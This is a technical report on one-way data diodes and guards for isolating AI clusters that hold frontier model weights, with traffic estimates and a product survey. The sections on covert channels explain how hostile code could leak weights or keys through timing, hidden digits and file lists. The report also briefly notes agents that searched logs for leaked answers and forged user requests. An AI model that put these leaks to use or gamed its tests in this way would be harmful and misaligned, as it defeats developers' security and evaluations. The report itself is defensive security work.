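# Data diodes and cross-domain solutions for isolated AI clusters

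## Isolated AI clusters and the devices that connect them

A data diode is a network device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A cross-domain solution connects networks of different sensitivity and enforces a policy on what data may pass between them. Government agencies developed the first data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s so that computers with classified files could receive outside data without sending anything back. Power plants and railways later adopted them to protect their control systems from attack.

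An artificial intelligence (AI) company that fears a foreign state will steal its models can disconnect the cluster of computers that holds them from every outside network. But the cluster still needs code and training data, and people outside still need experimental results and, once the model serves customers, its answers. Diodes and cross-domain solutions are the obvious devices for carrying that traffic. Whether they can carry it without also letting the model out depends on how much data has to cross in each direction and how well anyone can inspect it.

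### Why a state would steal weights

A thief would target a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organization RAND (2024), focuses on this kind of theft and draws on interviews with 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies. It cites estimates that the computing for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. A thief avoids all these costs but still needs a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing to run the model, which was estimated at the time to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

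A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. If the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, its theft affects the public as well as the company's shareholders. This is the main reason RAND considers attackers that commercial security teams usually leave out of their plans. RAND sorts attackers by resources and defines a security level (SL) to match each group.

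| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money and more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
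| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Systems at SL1 to SL4 are defined as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 is defined more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

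### What SL5 asks of the network

At SL4, the weights sit in a protected setup with a few managed connections, and hardware limits the total output over those connections to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent a year. SL5 also requires a completely isolated network for training and for research that touches the weights directly. The later SL5 Standard calls such a network a Weight Enclave. People work with it locally and in person. Taking information out should be rare, several people must review and approve each case, and the disc or other medium used may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month across all forms of communication.

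For models that serve customers, RAND proposed a variant of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that guards cryptographic keys. The redesigned module would keep the model's weights inside and let only answers out. RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

Comparing such limits with network equipment requires a unit conversion, because engineers state link speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second therefore moves 12.5 gigabytes per second. Frontier models, meaning the most capable of their day, take up terabytes. A model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) would cross that link in 80 seconds. A limit of 50 gigabytes per month, spread evenly over 30 days, comes to about 154,000 bits per second, roughly the combined speed of three old telephone modems. A thief who captured the entire allowance would need 20 months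 to collect the same model.

Oddly, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for a one-terabyte model. SL4 allows five percent of the model's size, or 50 gigabytes, to leave each year, while SL5 allows 600 gigabytes. The two are compatible, since SL5 includes every SL4 measure and its monthly allowance also covers discs and paper that people carry out by hand. But the limits are equal only for a 12-terabyte model, and RAND wanted more research on where to set the SL4 threshold. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly any burden on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and crippling. Settling that disagreement would require knowing how much data leaves the cluster in legitimate work.

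### Domains, diodes and guards

The vocabulary of cross-domain solutions comes from the military. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and one authority. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department briefing, gives as examples SIPRNet, an American military network for secret information, and the internal data bus of a vehicle. When two domains are connected, the more protected one is called the high side and the other the low side. In an AI company, the high side is the cluster that holds the model weights.

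An air gap means that an isolated cluster has no wired or wireless connection to other networks. Data crosses the gap only when somebody carries it on a disc or a drive. Attackers have learned to exploit these transfers, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as one of 38 routes to a model's weights.

A data diode replaces the person who carries data between networks on a disc. The simplest optical diode is a glass fiber with a light source at the sending end and a sensor at the receiving end. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can send a reply over the fiber, even if an attacker controls the machines at both ends. Most network protocols rely on confirmations from the receiver. A diode can't carry these back, so the sending machine can't confirm that a file arrived, and extra software on each side has to work around this.

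A cross-domain solution also inspects content. Adam contrasts it with a firewall, which normally joins networks of the same sensitivity and blocks unwanted traffic between them. A cross-domain solution opens a connection that is normally closed, allows a few services such as e-mail or file transfer through it, and filters the data itself. US defense agencies must choose from a government-managed list of such products or obtain an exception. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires officials to weigh the need for each flow between domains against its risk. It divides solutions into three kinds: access, transfer and multi-level.

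An access solution lets a person at one screen use systems in several domains without moving files between them. In the usual arrangement, as Adam describes it, the person sits on the high side, sending keystrokes and mouse movements to the low side and receiving screen images from it. AI researchers would often prefer the reverse, using the cluster from an ordinary office computer, but then the screen images travel from high to low. Uncompressed high-definition video at 60 frames per second carries about 3 gigabits per second, so a hostile program that displayed weight data as pixels could pass a terabyte to a recorder on the low side in about 45 minutes.

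A multi-level solution keeps data of different sensitivity in one system, attaches a trusted label to each item and uses the labels to control who may read what. This works against the goal of a company trying to keep its weights separate from everything else.

A transfer solution moves data between domains under a policy, either one way or both ways. A guard is a transfer solution that inspects, filters and rebuilds content before passing it on. For data going from high to low, the Department of Defense also defines a "reliable human review", in which someone who knows the subject checks that the material meets the policy. A person can review a memo this way, but fifty gigabytes of plain text is about eight billion words, which would take one person about 63 years to read without sleeping. Reviewers of transfers near the SL5 allowance would have to rely on software, or on knowing in advance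 what a legitimate file looks like.

### What direction does

A diode that points inward, from the low side to the high side, lets engineers send in software packages or training data while nothing comes back along that fiber. This is about as strong a guarantee of secrecy as a network can offer, but it doesn't keep out harmful code or data. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's isolated enrichment plant, needed no reply from inside to do its damage. Hostile code in a training library could likewise spoil a training run or alter a model without contacting the attacker. It could also lie dormant until an outbound path opened, such as the one researchers use to export their results.

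Many industrial sites point the diode outward, so that data can leave but nothing can enter. A dam operator, for example, can send outflow figures, which aren't secret, to people downstream without letting anyone outside control the floodgates. If the isolated network holds model weights, an outward diode still stops an attacker from sending commands over that fiber, but it also gives the weights a way out. At 100 gigabits per second, the example model could be copied out in the 80 seconds calculated above. RAND does suggest outward diodes in one case, to copy monitoring logs to where an intruder can't edit them. The logs go to a separate network that is otherwise air-gapped, which keeps the diode from becoming a route to the outside.

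Research needs data to flow both ways, because a team sends in an experiment, looks at the results, and changes the experiment. The team could install one diode in each direction, but the pair would offer no more physical protection against theft than an ordinary two-way connection, since an attacker could send instructions in on one fiber and take the weights out on the other. The pair still gives the defender one known point in each direction where a guard can examine the content and a hardware limit can restrict the volume. Security then depends on how good the guard and the limit are.

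Having researchers work inside, as SL5 largely requires, avoids some of this. Someone who reads a result on a screen in the secure room and then leaves has still used an outbound path, though a very narrow one. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, but no one can memorize terabytes of weights or a large set of test results. Customers also need to receive their answers outside the room.

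### Covert channels and steganography

Guards and volume limits act on planned traffic, but information can also leave through things not intended as messages. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *covert channel* as an unintended or unauthorized channel that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the system's policy without either exceeding its access rights.

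If an inward link is not a true diode and the high side confirms each packet it receives, the timing of those confirmations can leak data. A hostile program on the high side sends some confirmations at once and delays others slightly, and an accomplice on the low side reads a quick one as 1 and a slow one as 0. At a thousand confirmations per second, this leaks 125 bytes per second. The one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt them with that key.

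Steganography hides data inside ordinary-looking content. Suppose a researcher exports a table of 8,000 measurements, each to six decimal places. A hostile program could hide 1,000 bytes in the table by adjusting the last digit of each measurement, making it even for 0 and odd for 1. Each figure would change by at most a millionth, so a guard that checks for numbers in the expected range would find nothing wrong. The guard could round everything to four places, which would destroy the message along with some precision the researcher may have wanted. The program could then use the fourth digit, at more risk of somebody noticing. At 1,000 bytes per table, moving a terabyte would take a billion tables. Limiting export volume therefore helps even where inspection fails, but it helps less as researchers are allowed to send out more data.

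### AI data centers in 2026

Existing data centers are much less isolated than this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most common security standards with the needs of a single-owner site that trains frontier models, and concludes that the standards were not written for such sites. They concentrate on traffic across the perimeter, whereas most traffic in a training cluster runs between its own machines, at speeds where the usual monitoring may be infeasible. They do not adequately cover checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that a long training run saves so that it can recover from a failure. An intruder who reaches the controllers that operators use to manage servers remotely could spread across the cluster. Companies therefore have to treat the site like any other data center or improvise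 their own controls. The paper reviews only the standards, so it does not measure how well any particular company's improvised controls work.

The US government is still working on guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft that was open for comment until late September, describes its threat analysis as groundwork for future guidelines and refers to a security framework for the whole data center as an ongoing effort. Its reference design has four zones, for computing, storage, management and access from outside. The storage zone often takes in data from external systems and may also share models with external parties.

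## What a frontier training run moves in and out

The companies with the most valuable weights publish little about how they train them, so figures for a run's traffic have to come from developers who release their weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six fully open models, released with their training data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints. The largest has 379 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model of 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights and reported many details of the run. Both reports give enough detail to work out what would have had to cross the boundary of an isolated cluster, though neither describes one.

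### Data and software going in

The institute trained its largest model on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and Moonshot used about as many. An English token averages about four characters, or four bytes, so 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes. Converting the text to token numbers in advance leaves the total about the same, because the institute's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens is too large for two-byte numbers and the next standard size is four bytes. The data the institute published takes up only 21.6 terabytes, although four of its models trained on 22 trillion tokens. Compression probably explains much of the gap, and the release may omit public datasets available elsewhere.

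This text can arrive slowly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another fully open run, whose first 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days. At four bytes per token, the cluster read 22 terabytes at an average of 5.7 megabytes per second, which a 50-megabit home internet connection could have supplied. A developer would more likely copy everything in before starting, and a 100-gigabit link could carry 60 terabytes in under 90 minutes.

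How much text crosses also depends on where the developer prepares it. The Olmo team drew its 6-trillion-token mix from a pool of 9 trillion. Bringing in the whole pool would add 12 terabytes and let researchers adjust the mix inside. Text that a model writes for training may never cross, because a company that used its own protected model to write it would have to do so on the high side. The institute's corpus includes about 10 trillion of these synthetic tokens. For the text that does cross, software can easily check that every token number belongs to the vocabulary, but it can't tell whether someone planted passages to change the model's behavior.

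Images and video take up far more space than text. Five billion images of 200 kilobytes each would fill a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), as would a million hours of video at a gigabyte per hour. These are estimates, and a real collection could be several times larger. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a fully open model trained on more than text and comes with a public list of every dataset used, including versions and licenses. A developer could add a cryptographic fingerprint for each file to such a list, and the high side could reject any file that didn't match. The files would still be riskier than plain text, because a malformed image can exploit a bug in the program that opens it. Converting images to raw pixels on the low side would remove most of that risk, but a one-megapixel image would grow from 200 kilobytes to 3 megabytes.

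The developer's own training code is small. Together with the packages it depends on, it might come to tens of gigabytes, with small changes every day. Firmware, the software built into devices such as network cards, might need a few gigabytes of updates several times a year. Vendors sign these files digitally, which shows who made a file but not whether it is harmless. Most updates can wait hours or days for testing, but an urgent security fix may not be able to wait that long.

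Container images can take up more space than the training text. A container image packages a program with the operating-system files and libraries it needs. AI developers use these images to set up sandboxes, isolated environments where a model in training can run commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the sandbox platform of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In one week of early 2026, the platform's active images and related files came to almost 134 terabytes, more than twice the training text in the example. That total is for files in use that week, not new arrivals. AI agents build many of the environments on the platform itself, and 30 terabytes, with duplicates removed, covered the files that 70 percent of container tasks used. An isolated cluster would need one large delivery and then regular updates.

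### Traffic that never needs to leave

The heaviest traffic is between the accelerators, the specialized chips that do the training. Each of Moonshot's servers had eight chips and eight 400-gigabit-per-second network links. The smallest setup its software supported had 32 servers, with a combined network capacity of 12.8 terabytes per second. At that speed, the whole 60-terabyte training text would pass in about five seconds. If the run stays at one site, none of this traffic crosses the boundary.

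Checkpoints can stay inside too, and their size depends on their purpose. Running a model takes only the weights. The institute stores its largest model at two bytes per parameter, which gives the published file size of 758 gigabytes. Resuming an interrupted run also takes data from the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. This data usually includes a more precise master copy of each parameter and one or two running averages of its recent adjustments, each stored in four bytes. Moonshot's optimizer, Muon, keeps one average, while the widely used AdamW keeps two. The arithmetic for a model the size of Moonshot's is as follows.

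| What the checkpoint contains | Bytes per parameter | Size for 1.04 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 0.5 | About 0.5 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| Master copy and Muon data | 8 | 8.3 TB |
| Master copy and AdamW data | 12 | 12.5 TB |

The 4-bit figure is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that runs with most of its weights at 4 bits, though training keeps a 32-bit master copy. A thief would therefore leave the optimizer data behind and take the smallest version that still works well. That version's size, called the effective weight size, may be only a sixteenth of the full training checkpoint.

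Clusters save checkpoints often. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of research models, saved a full training state every 20 billion tokens. At that interval, Moonshot's run would have produced 775 checkpoints totaling 6.4 petabytes, though a developer could delete most of them during the run. Checkpoints can stay on the high side for recovering from failures, comparing stages of training and starting new experiments. The institute published 68 checkpoints of its largest model because it wanted outsiders to study them. A company guarding its weights would move them out mainly to deliver the finished model to another site.

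Later stages of training add more copies of model weights. DeepSeek trained its final model to imitate more than ten specialist models, whose weights it kept in central storage and loaded as needed. The servers that generate a model's practice answers also need copies of its current weights. The high side therefore has to include the storage and these servers as well as the training cluster.

### What people outside need to see

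Researchers monitor a run mainly through its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens at 67 million per step, which took about 231,000 steps. The company published a loss curve showing nearly every step. At four bytes per value, the curve's data takes up less than a megabyte.

More detailed measurements can produce much larger files. To keep training stable, Moonshot's software also computed a maximum value at each step for each of 64 attention heads (the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another) in each of 61 layers. Exporting all of these values would take 3.6 gigabytes, but the published chart shows only the overall maximum at each step, which also takes less than a megabyte. A guard can check that such a file has the right number of values and that each is in a plausible range, then round the values to limit how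 much data could be hidden in them.

Metrics can leave the secure site with a delay if the run is monitored from inside. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in loss and sometimes had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The Olmo team priced its 1,024 chips at $2 per hour each, so a day spent on a spoiled run of that size would waste about $49,000. Staff inside the site or an automatic alarm could catch the problem within minutes, and colleagues outside could see the same loss curve an hour later.

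System logs are too large to export whole. If each of 128 servers wrote one kilobyte of log messages per second, they would produce 330 gigabytes a month, over six times the 50 gigabytes that RAND would allow out of an SL5 cluster. The volume is also hard to predict. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent once ran a command that prints the same letter endlessly, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of output. Engineers can instead search the logs inside the cluster and export the few lines they need.

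A software vendor may need one of those lines to fix a bug, and a typical error report takes a few kilobytes. Vendors sometimes also want a memory dump, a copy of everything in a machine's memory when it crashed. In Moonshot's smallest setup, each chip's memory held about 8 gigabytes of weights, so dumps from a few hundred chips could contain the entire model. Bug reports from an isolated cluster would therefore have to be plain text.

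Evaluations, which measure a model's abilities, produce both tiny and large outputs. The pass-or-fail results of a 500-task test fit in 63 bytes. DeepSeek allows its model up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens on one coding task. A transcript of that length is about two megabytes, so 500 of them would take about a gigabyte.

Researchers need to read some of the transcripts, because a score can mislead. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched logs for leaked answers and tried to forge user requests, and they warn that the final output alone doesn't reliably show whether a model solved a task as intended. But a transcript is free-form text written by the model, so a guard can check little beyond its length and character set. It would be safer to read the transcripts on the isolated side and take out short notes.

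### Traffic that needs an immediate answer

Remote work is awkward because people notice delays of about a tenth of a second when they type. If each researcher's text window fills with 2,000 new characters every ten seconds, a hundred researchers working eight hours a day would receive about 12 gigabytes a month from the cluster, well within RAND's limit. A full graphical desktop, sent as compressed video at 2 megabits per second, would take 7.2 gigabytes per working day, so one researcher would use up the monthly allowance in seven days.

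The need for remote access changes during a run. The Olmo team's main training took about 47 days, mostly on one long job. The final stages took nine days, but the team ran each stage several times with different settings. A developer that can't keep its researchers on site permanently could bring them in for the final stages.

Researchers now use coding agents in training work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports using AI tools to help write training software and low-level chip code, and to manage experiments. If the agent's model runs at an outside provider, every file, error message and measurement the agent reads must leave the cluster. A session that reads 100,000 tokens sends about 400 kilobytes, so a thousand such sessions a day would send about 12 gigabytes a month, or several times that if the software resends the whole conversation at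 each step. An AI company can avoid this by running the agent on its own model inside the cluster, but that puts a program able to run commands close to the weights.

Reinforcement learning creates the largest interactive flow. The model receives a task, issues commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes. A checking program then scores the outcome, and the cluster adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. The institute trained versions of its largest model this way, using sandboxes, a search engine and simulated users. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

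DeepSeek already separates its training servers from the sandboxes, which run untrusted code and may connect to outside networks. All requests pass through one gateway. The gateway looks like a natural boundary for an isolated cluster, with the sandboxes on the low side, but the model's commands would then have to leave the high side. At one kilobyte per sandbox, 3 million sandboxes would receive 3 gigabytes a day. At a more realistic 20 kilobytes, they would receive 60 gigabytes a day. A guard could not check the commands against a fixed format, because they may include any code the model writes.

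Slow inspection would also be a problem. A 0.1-second delay on each of 500 commands adds 50 seconds to a task, which is tolerable when half of DeepSeek's containers last more than 17 minutes. If a person spent one minute checking each command, the task would take over eight hours longer.

The alternative is to keep the sandboxes on the high side and cut them off from the internet. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service, which created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. In the later runs, software rules blocked the sandboxes' outgoing connections. The team also tested 500 known solutions to programming tasks, and blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on only 11. Most of these tasks don't need the internet, and a developer can find the exceptions before training starts. The tasks came from one public benchmark, so other kinds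 of work could need the internet more often.

In a live check, the same team found that all six sandboxes labeled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the service installed the software rules that block it. With no physical route out of the cluster, the sandboxes could not have reached the internet even without those rules.

A local copy of the public package libraries can replace many live downloads. DeepSeek's platform lets each task reach only approved package sites, but its agents still used such services to find existing implementations of code they were supposed to write. A fixed local copy would prevent some of this and keep package requests inside the cluster.

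Other tools can be simulated. Moonshot collected over 3,000 real tools, generated more than 20,000 synthetic ones and built a simulator to answer the model's calls to them. The company acknowledged that simulation is imperfect and ran real code in sandboxes for programming tasks, but those sandboxes can also run inside the isolated cluster.

Web search is harder to replace. A stored copy of part of the web, with its own search engine, would work for many training tasks, but it can't show how a model handles today's news or a site that changes as it is used. A million live searches a day at 100 bytes each would send out only 3 gigabytes a month. But the model chooses the words of every search, so each one could carry a few bytes of hidden data.

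### The ledger

In the ledger below, "derived" means calculated from published figures, and "estimate" means that at least one important input is an assumption. All the limits on delay are estimates.

| Flow | Direction | Volume | Basis | Frequency; tolerable delay | Can software check the format? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | In | 60 TB | Estimate from published token counts | Once, plus additions; days | Yes, but not for planted text |
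| Images and video | In | 1 PB or more | Estimate | Once, plus additions; weeks | Partly |
| Code and packages | In | Tens of GB | Estimate | Daily; hours | Origin, not behavior |
| Container images | In | 134 TB active in a week | Published | One delivery, then updates; days | Origin, not behavior |
| Firmware | In | A few GB | Estimate | Several times a year; days | Origin, not behavior |
| Traffic between accelerators | Stays inside | Up to 12.8 TB per second | Derived | Constant; microseconds | No need |
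| Training checkpoints | Stay inside | 8.3 TB each | Estimate | Every few hours; minutes | No need |
| System logs | Mostly stay inside | 330 GB a month | Estimate | Constant; hours for extracts | Partly |
| Metrics and plots | Out | Under 1 MB per curve | Derived | Hourly; an hour | Yes, except the last digits |
| Test scores | Out | 63 bytes per 500 tasks | Derived | Daily; hours | Yes |
| Test transcripts | Out | Up to 2 MB each | Estimate from published limit | Daily; a day | Hardly |
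| Bug reports | Out | A few KB each | Estimate | Weekly; a day | Partly |
| Remote work | Both | Out: 12 GB a month as text, 7.2 GB per person per day as video | Estimate | All day; a tenth of a second | Text partly, video hardly |
| Outside coding agents | Both | Out: 12 GB a month or more | Estimate | All day; seconds | Hardly |
| Commands to outside sandboxes | Both | Out: 90 GB a month or more | Estimate from published count | Constant; under a second | Hardly |
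| Live web searches | Both | Out: 3 GB a month | Estimate | Constant; seconds | Hardly |

The large transfers all go inward and can wait for days, which suits a diode. Outbound, twenty curves, a hundred long transcripts and a month's scores and bug reports come to about 220 megabytes, less than half a percent of RAND's monthly allowance. Remote sessions, outside coding agents and live tools are harder to handle because each needs a reply within seconds and sends out material that a guard can hardly check. Moving the people, agents and sandboxes inside removes most of that traffic, but not live web searches.

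## The 100-gigabit commercial data diode

A working inward diode installation consists of a one-way optical link and a server on each side. Companies have sold such systems at 1 and 10 gigabits per second for years, and several now offer hardware for 100 gigabits.

### From one server to the other

Suppose an engineer wants to send a file of training text into the cluster. Their computer delivers it over a normal connection to the low-side sending server, which some makers call the pitcher. The pitcher stores the file, cuts it into numbered packets and sends them with the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which doesn't require the receiver to confirm receipt. The packets cross a single fiber as pulses of light. The receiving server, or catcher, puts the packets in order, rebuilds the file and delivers it over another normal connection to storage inside the cluster.

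Most file-transfer software uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which two machines complete a handshake before any data moves and the receiver confirms what it gets. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes how diodes for industrial control systems handle this two-way exchange. Software on the sending side imitates the handshake and confirmations, and software on the receiving side opens a separate connection to the real destination. A "delivered" notice to the sender therefore means only that the file reached the pitcher on the sending side.

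The Danish diode maker Arbit (2024) lists e-mail, shared folders, time signals and video streams as traffic that works over a one-way link. Only the disk space on the two servers limits the size of a file. Remote login can't work, because every step depends on a reply.

An ordinary optical transceiver, the plug-in module at each end of a fiber link, contains both a laser and a light sensor. Data diode makers remove the return direction in different ways. Each module in Patton's *FiberPlex QSFX-100DD 100 Gigabit QSFP Data Diode Module for Uni-Directional Cyber Security* has only a transmitter or only a receiver, and a single opening for a fiber. BAE Systems' *Data Diode* is a box in the middle of the fiber that repeats the light signal from its input to its output, and its electronics can't pass anything the other way. The diode in Thales' *Elips Secure Diode* is a passive optical part with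 no power supply, electronics or software.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a homemade diode built for about $70 from two gigabit converters, a fiber splitter and electrical tape that blocks the receiving converter's laser. Anybody in the room can peel off the tape, so the high-side module of an inward diode should contain no laser.

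### Starting a link that gets no answer

Two-way equipment treats a missing return signal as a broken cable. *10Gig Link Fault Signaling* (Lynskey, 2001) explains that when a 10-gigabit device stops receiving light, it sends a fault signal to its partner, which then stops sending data. A diode's transmitter never receives light, so under the normal rules it would send fault signals instead of data.

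Engineers noticed the problem while still writing the 10-gigabit standard. One message in the IEEE 802.3 mailing-list thread *Link Fault Signalling* urged chip makers to add a non-standard mode in which the transmitter "goes on talking anyway". The Ethernet standard now includes a clause for one-way links, and Intel's *Link Fault Signaling* describes the setting that applies it in one of the company's chip designs.

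Some commercial switches can also force a port to start without a return signal, at speeds up to 100 gigabits per second. According to Pluribus Networks' *Configuring Forced Port Link-up*, the operator has to turn off auto-negotiation (in which the two ends agree on a speed and other settings), link training (in which they tune their signals to each other), and fault detection. With fault detection off, a cut cable raises no alarm on the sending switch, so the operator has to query the transceiver to find it.

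Story and den Besten got around the same problem with the splitter, which sends part of the transmitter's light back into the transmitter's own receiver so that the converter detects a signal and starts up. The loop stays on the low side and carries nothing from the high side. They also had to enter the catcher's network address by hand for some programs, since a computer normally finds its neighbor's address by sending a request and receiving a reply.

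### Lost packets

On a two-way link, TCP resends any packet that the receiver doesn't acknowledge, and it slows down when packets are lost. The pitcher can do neither because it gets no feedback about lost packets.

Story and den Besten measured where packets were lost. They sent 125 megabytes at a time over fiber between two small Linux computers, 10,000 times for each software setting. In 99.99 percent of the losses, the packet reached the receiving computer, which discarded it because the receiving program hadn't emptied its buffer in time. Netcat, a common networking tool with no protection against loss, completed 93.89 percent of its transfers. A simple program they wrote completed all 10,000 when it used large packets, sent at no more than 500 megabits per second, and wrote the received data to its output in a separate thread so writing didn't delay reading.

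A fixed sending rate, below what the catcher can handle, therefore replaces TCP's automatic slowing. But a lower rate isn't always more reliable. When the same program read and wrote in a single thread, only 33 percent of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.6 percent at full speed, so an operator has to test the rate on the actual machines. Pydiode, the more complete program that Story and den Besten later wrote, fills any gaps with padding to keep the rate steady.

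Some packets will still go missing, and forward error correction lets the catcher rebuild them. The pitcher calculates extra repair packets from the data and sends them along with it. Suppose two packets each hold one number, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3. The pitcher sends four packets:

- *a* = 5
- *b* = 3
- *a* + *b* = 8
- *a* + 2*b* = 11

If the first two packets are lost, the catcher subtracts 8 from 11 to get *b* = 3, then subtracts 3 from 8 to get *a* = 5. Any two of the four packets are enough to recover both numbers. Real codes do the same with whole packets, using a form of arithmetic in which the results never take up more bits than the data.

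They also need proportionally less repair data. UDPcast, an open-source program that Story and den Besten tested, can add 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets, so the receiver can recover the data after losing any 32 of the 160. But losses come in clusters, because an overflowing buffer discards one packet after another. A sender can spread these losses out by sending packets from eight groups in turn. A gap of 256 consecutive packets then removes 32 from each group, the most it can lose and still be recovered. In the tests, every transfer with this setting succeeded at 750 megabits per second, but about one in 800 failed at a full gigabit. With only 8 repair packets per group, failed transfers had typically lost 238 packets and successful ones 7.

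Lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, had a similar problem. With its default of 2 percent repair data, 99.29 percent of transfers succeeded. With 50 percent repair data, all transfers succeeded and took 1.61 seconds on average, a rate of about 620 megabits of useful data per second on a gigabit link.

Pydiode sends 100 packets, sends the same 100 again and moves on, so it can tolerate the loss of up to 100 in a row. All 10,000 transfers succeeded at about 430 megabits per second. Repetition uses half the link's capacity but keeps the program short, at 1,887 lines of code. Lidi has 3,592 lines and uses outside libraries with another 887,355. Code size matters for security because the receiving program runs on the high side and processes whatever arrives. A bug in it could let hostile packets take over the receiving computer, even though the attacker would get no reply.

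At the end of a transfer, pydiode also sends a checksum, a short fingerprint of the data, which the catcher compares with the fingerprint of what it received. This detects damage but doesn't repair it, and some damage is likely in a large delivery. The 60 terabytes of training text from the earlier estimate equal 480,000 of the test transfers. If 3 in 10,000 transfers failed on average, a test of 10,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, and the full delivery would have about 144.

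The catcher can then print a list of the damaged files, and a person can ask the low side to resend them, but the list is a small outbound path. In a delivery of 60,000 files, a choice of ten "damaged" ones can encode about 17 bytes, so a hostile program on the catcher could leak a 256-bit encryption key in two false lists. An automatic confirmation would be faster, but its timing could also leak data. The pitcher can avoid both problems by sending the whole delivery two or three times without waiting for a request, and the catcher can fill its gaps from the later copies.

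### Rates and certificates

Many diode makers advertise a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Its evaluation assurance levels (EAL) run from 1 to 7 and measure how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product. EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical description of the design. A plus sign after the level means the evaluation went beyond that level's requirements.

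Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), renewed the certificate for Arbit's 10-gigabit diode in February at EAL7+, valid until February 2031. The evaluation covered a plug-in receiver module and its installation guide, but not the two servers or their software. Arbit hands over the module and guide in person so that nobody can swap them on the way. In the specification for the evaluation, Arbit (2025) states that the module's input can't emit light, but doesn't promise that data entering the module will come out at the other end. Arbit also assumes that a competent installer prevents signal leakage and that the site protects the module from tampering. The certificate is thus good evidence that nothing leaves the cluster through this fiber, but not that files arrive intact.

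Although the certificate is for a higher level, other countries recognize it only up to EAL2 under the international agreement on Common Criteria certificates, which the United States has joined.

A certificate may not cover every speed a maker sells. BAE Systems offers its diode at 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits per second, but its 2018 data sheet limits the EAL7+ certificate to the two slower variants. The same limit applies to the diode's listing among the US government's approved cross-domain products. The company's product page, *Cross Domain Solutions*, advertises "maximum unidirectional throughput" and EAL7+ together without mentioning the limit. Fox-IT's *Fox DataDiode* also advertises 1 to 10 gigabits per second and EAL7+ without specifying which speeds the certificate covers.

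The makers of 100-gigabit diodes name no security certificates for them. Patton lists its modules as available for pre-order and cites standards for electrical interference and hazardous materials. Garland Technology's *1U Hardware Data Diode* has four one-way pairs of 100-gigabit ports in one box and needs no configuration. Garland designed it to feed copies of network traffic to monitoring tools, so a buyer would have to supply the pitcher and catcher. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon Torrent* comes closer to a complete system, with a pair of diode cards, a server and the software for both sides.

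| Product | Maker's stated rate | Evaluation or approval |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems Data Diode | 100 Mb/s, 1 Gb/s, 10 Gb/s | EAL7+ for 100 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s only |
| Fox-IT Fox DataDiode | 1 to 10 Gb/s | EAL7+ and NATO certificates; speed not stated |
| Arbit Data Diode | 1 Gb/s, 10 Gb/s | EAL7+ for both; 10 Gb/s renewed in 2026 |
| Thales Elips Secure Diode | Up to 25 Gb/s | Approved up to French Très Secret, NATO Secret and EU Secret |
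| Owl Cyber Defense Talon Torrent | Up to 10 or 100 Gb/s | None named |
| Patton QSFX-100DD | 100 Gb/s | None named |
| Garland Technology 1U Hardware Data Diode | Four pairs at 100 Gb/s | None named |

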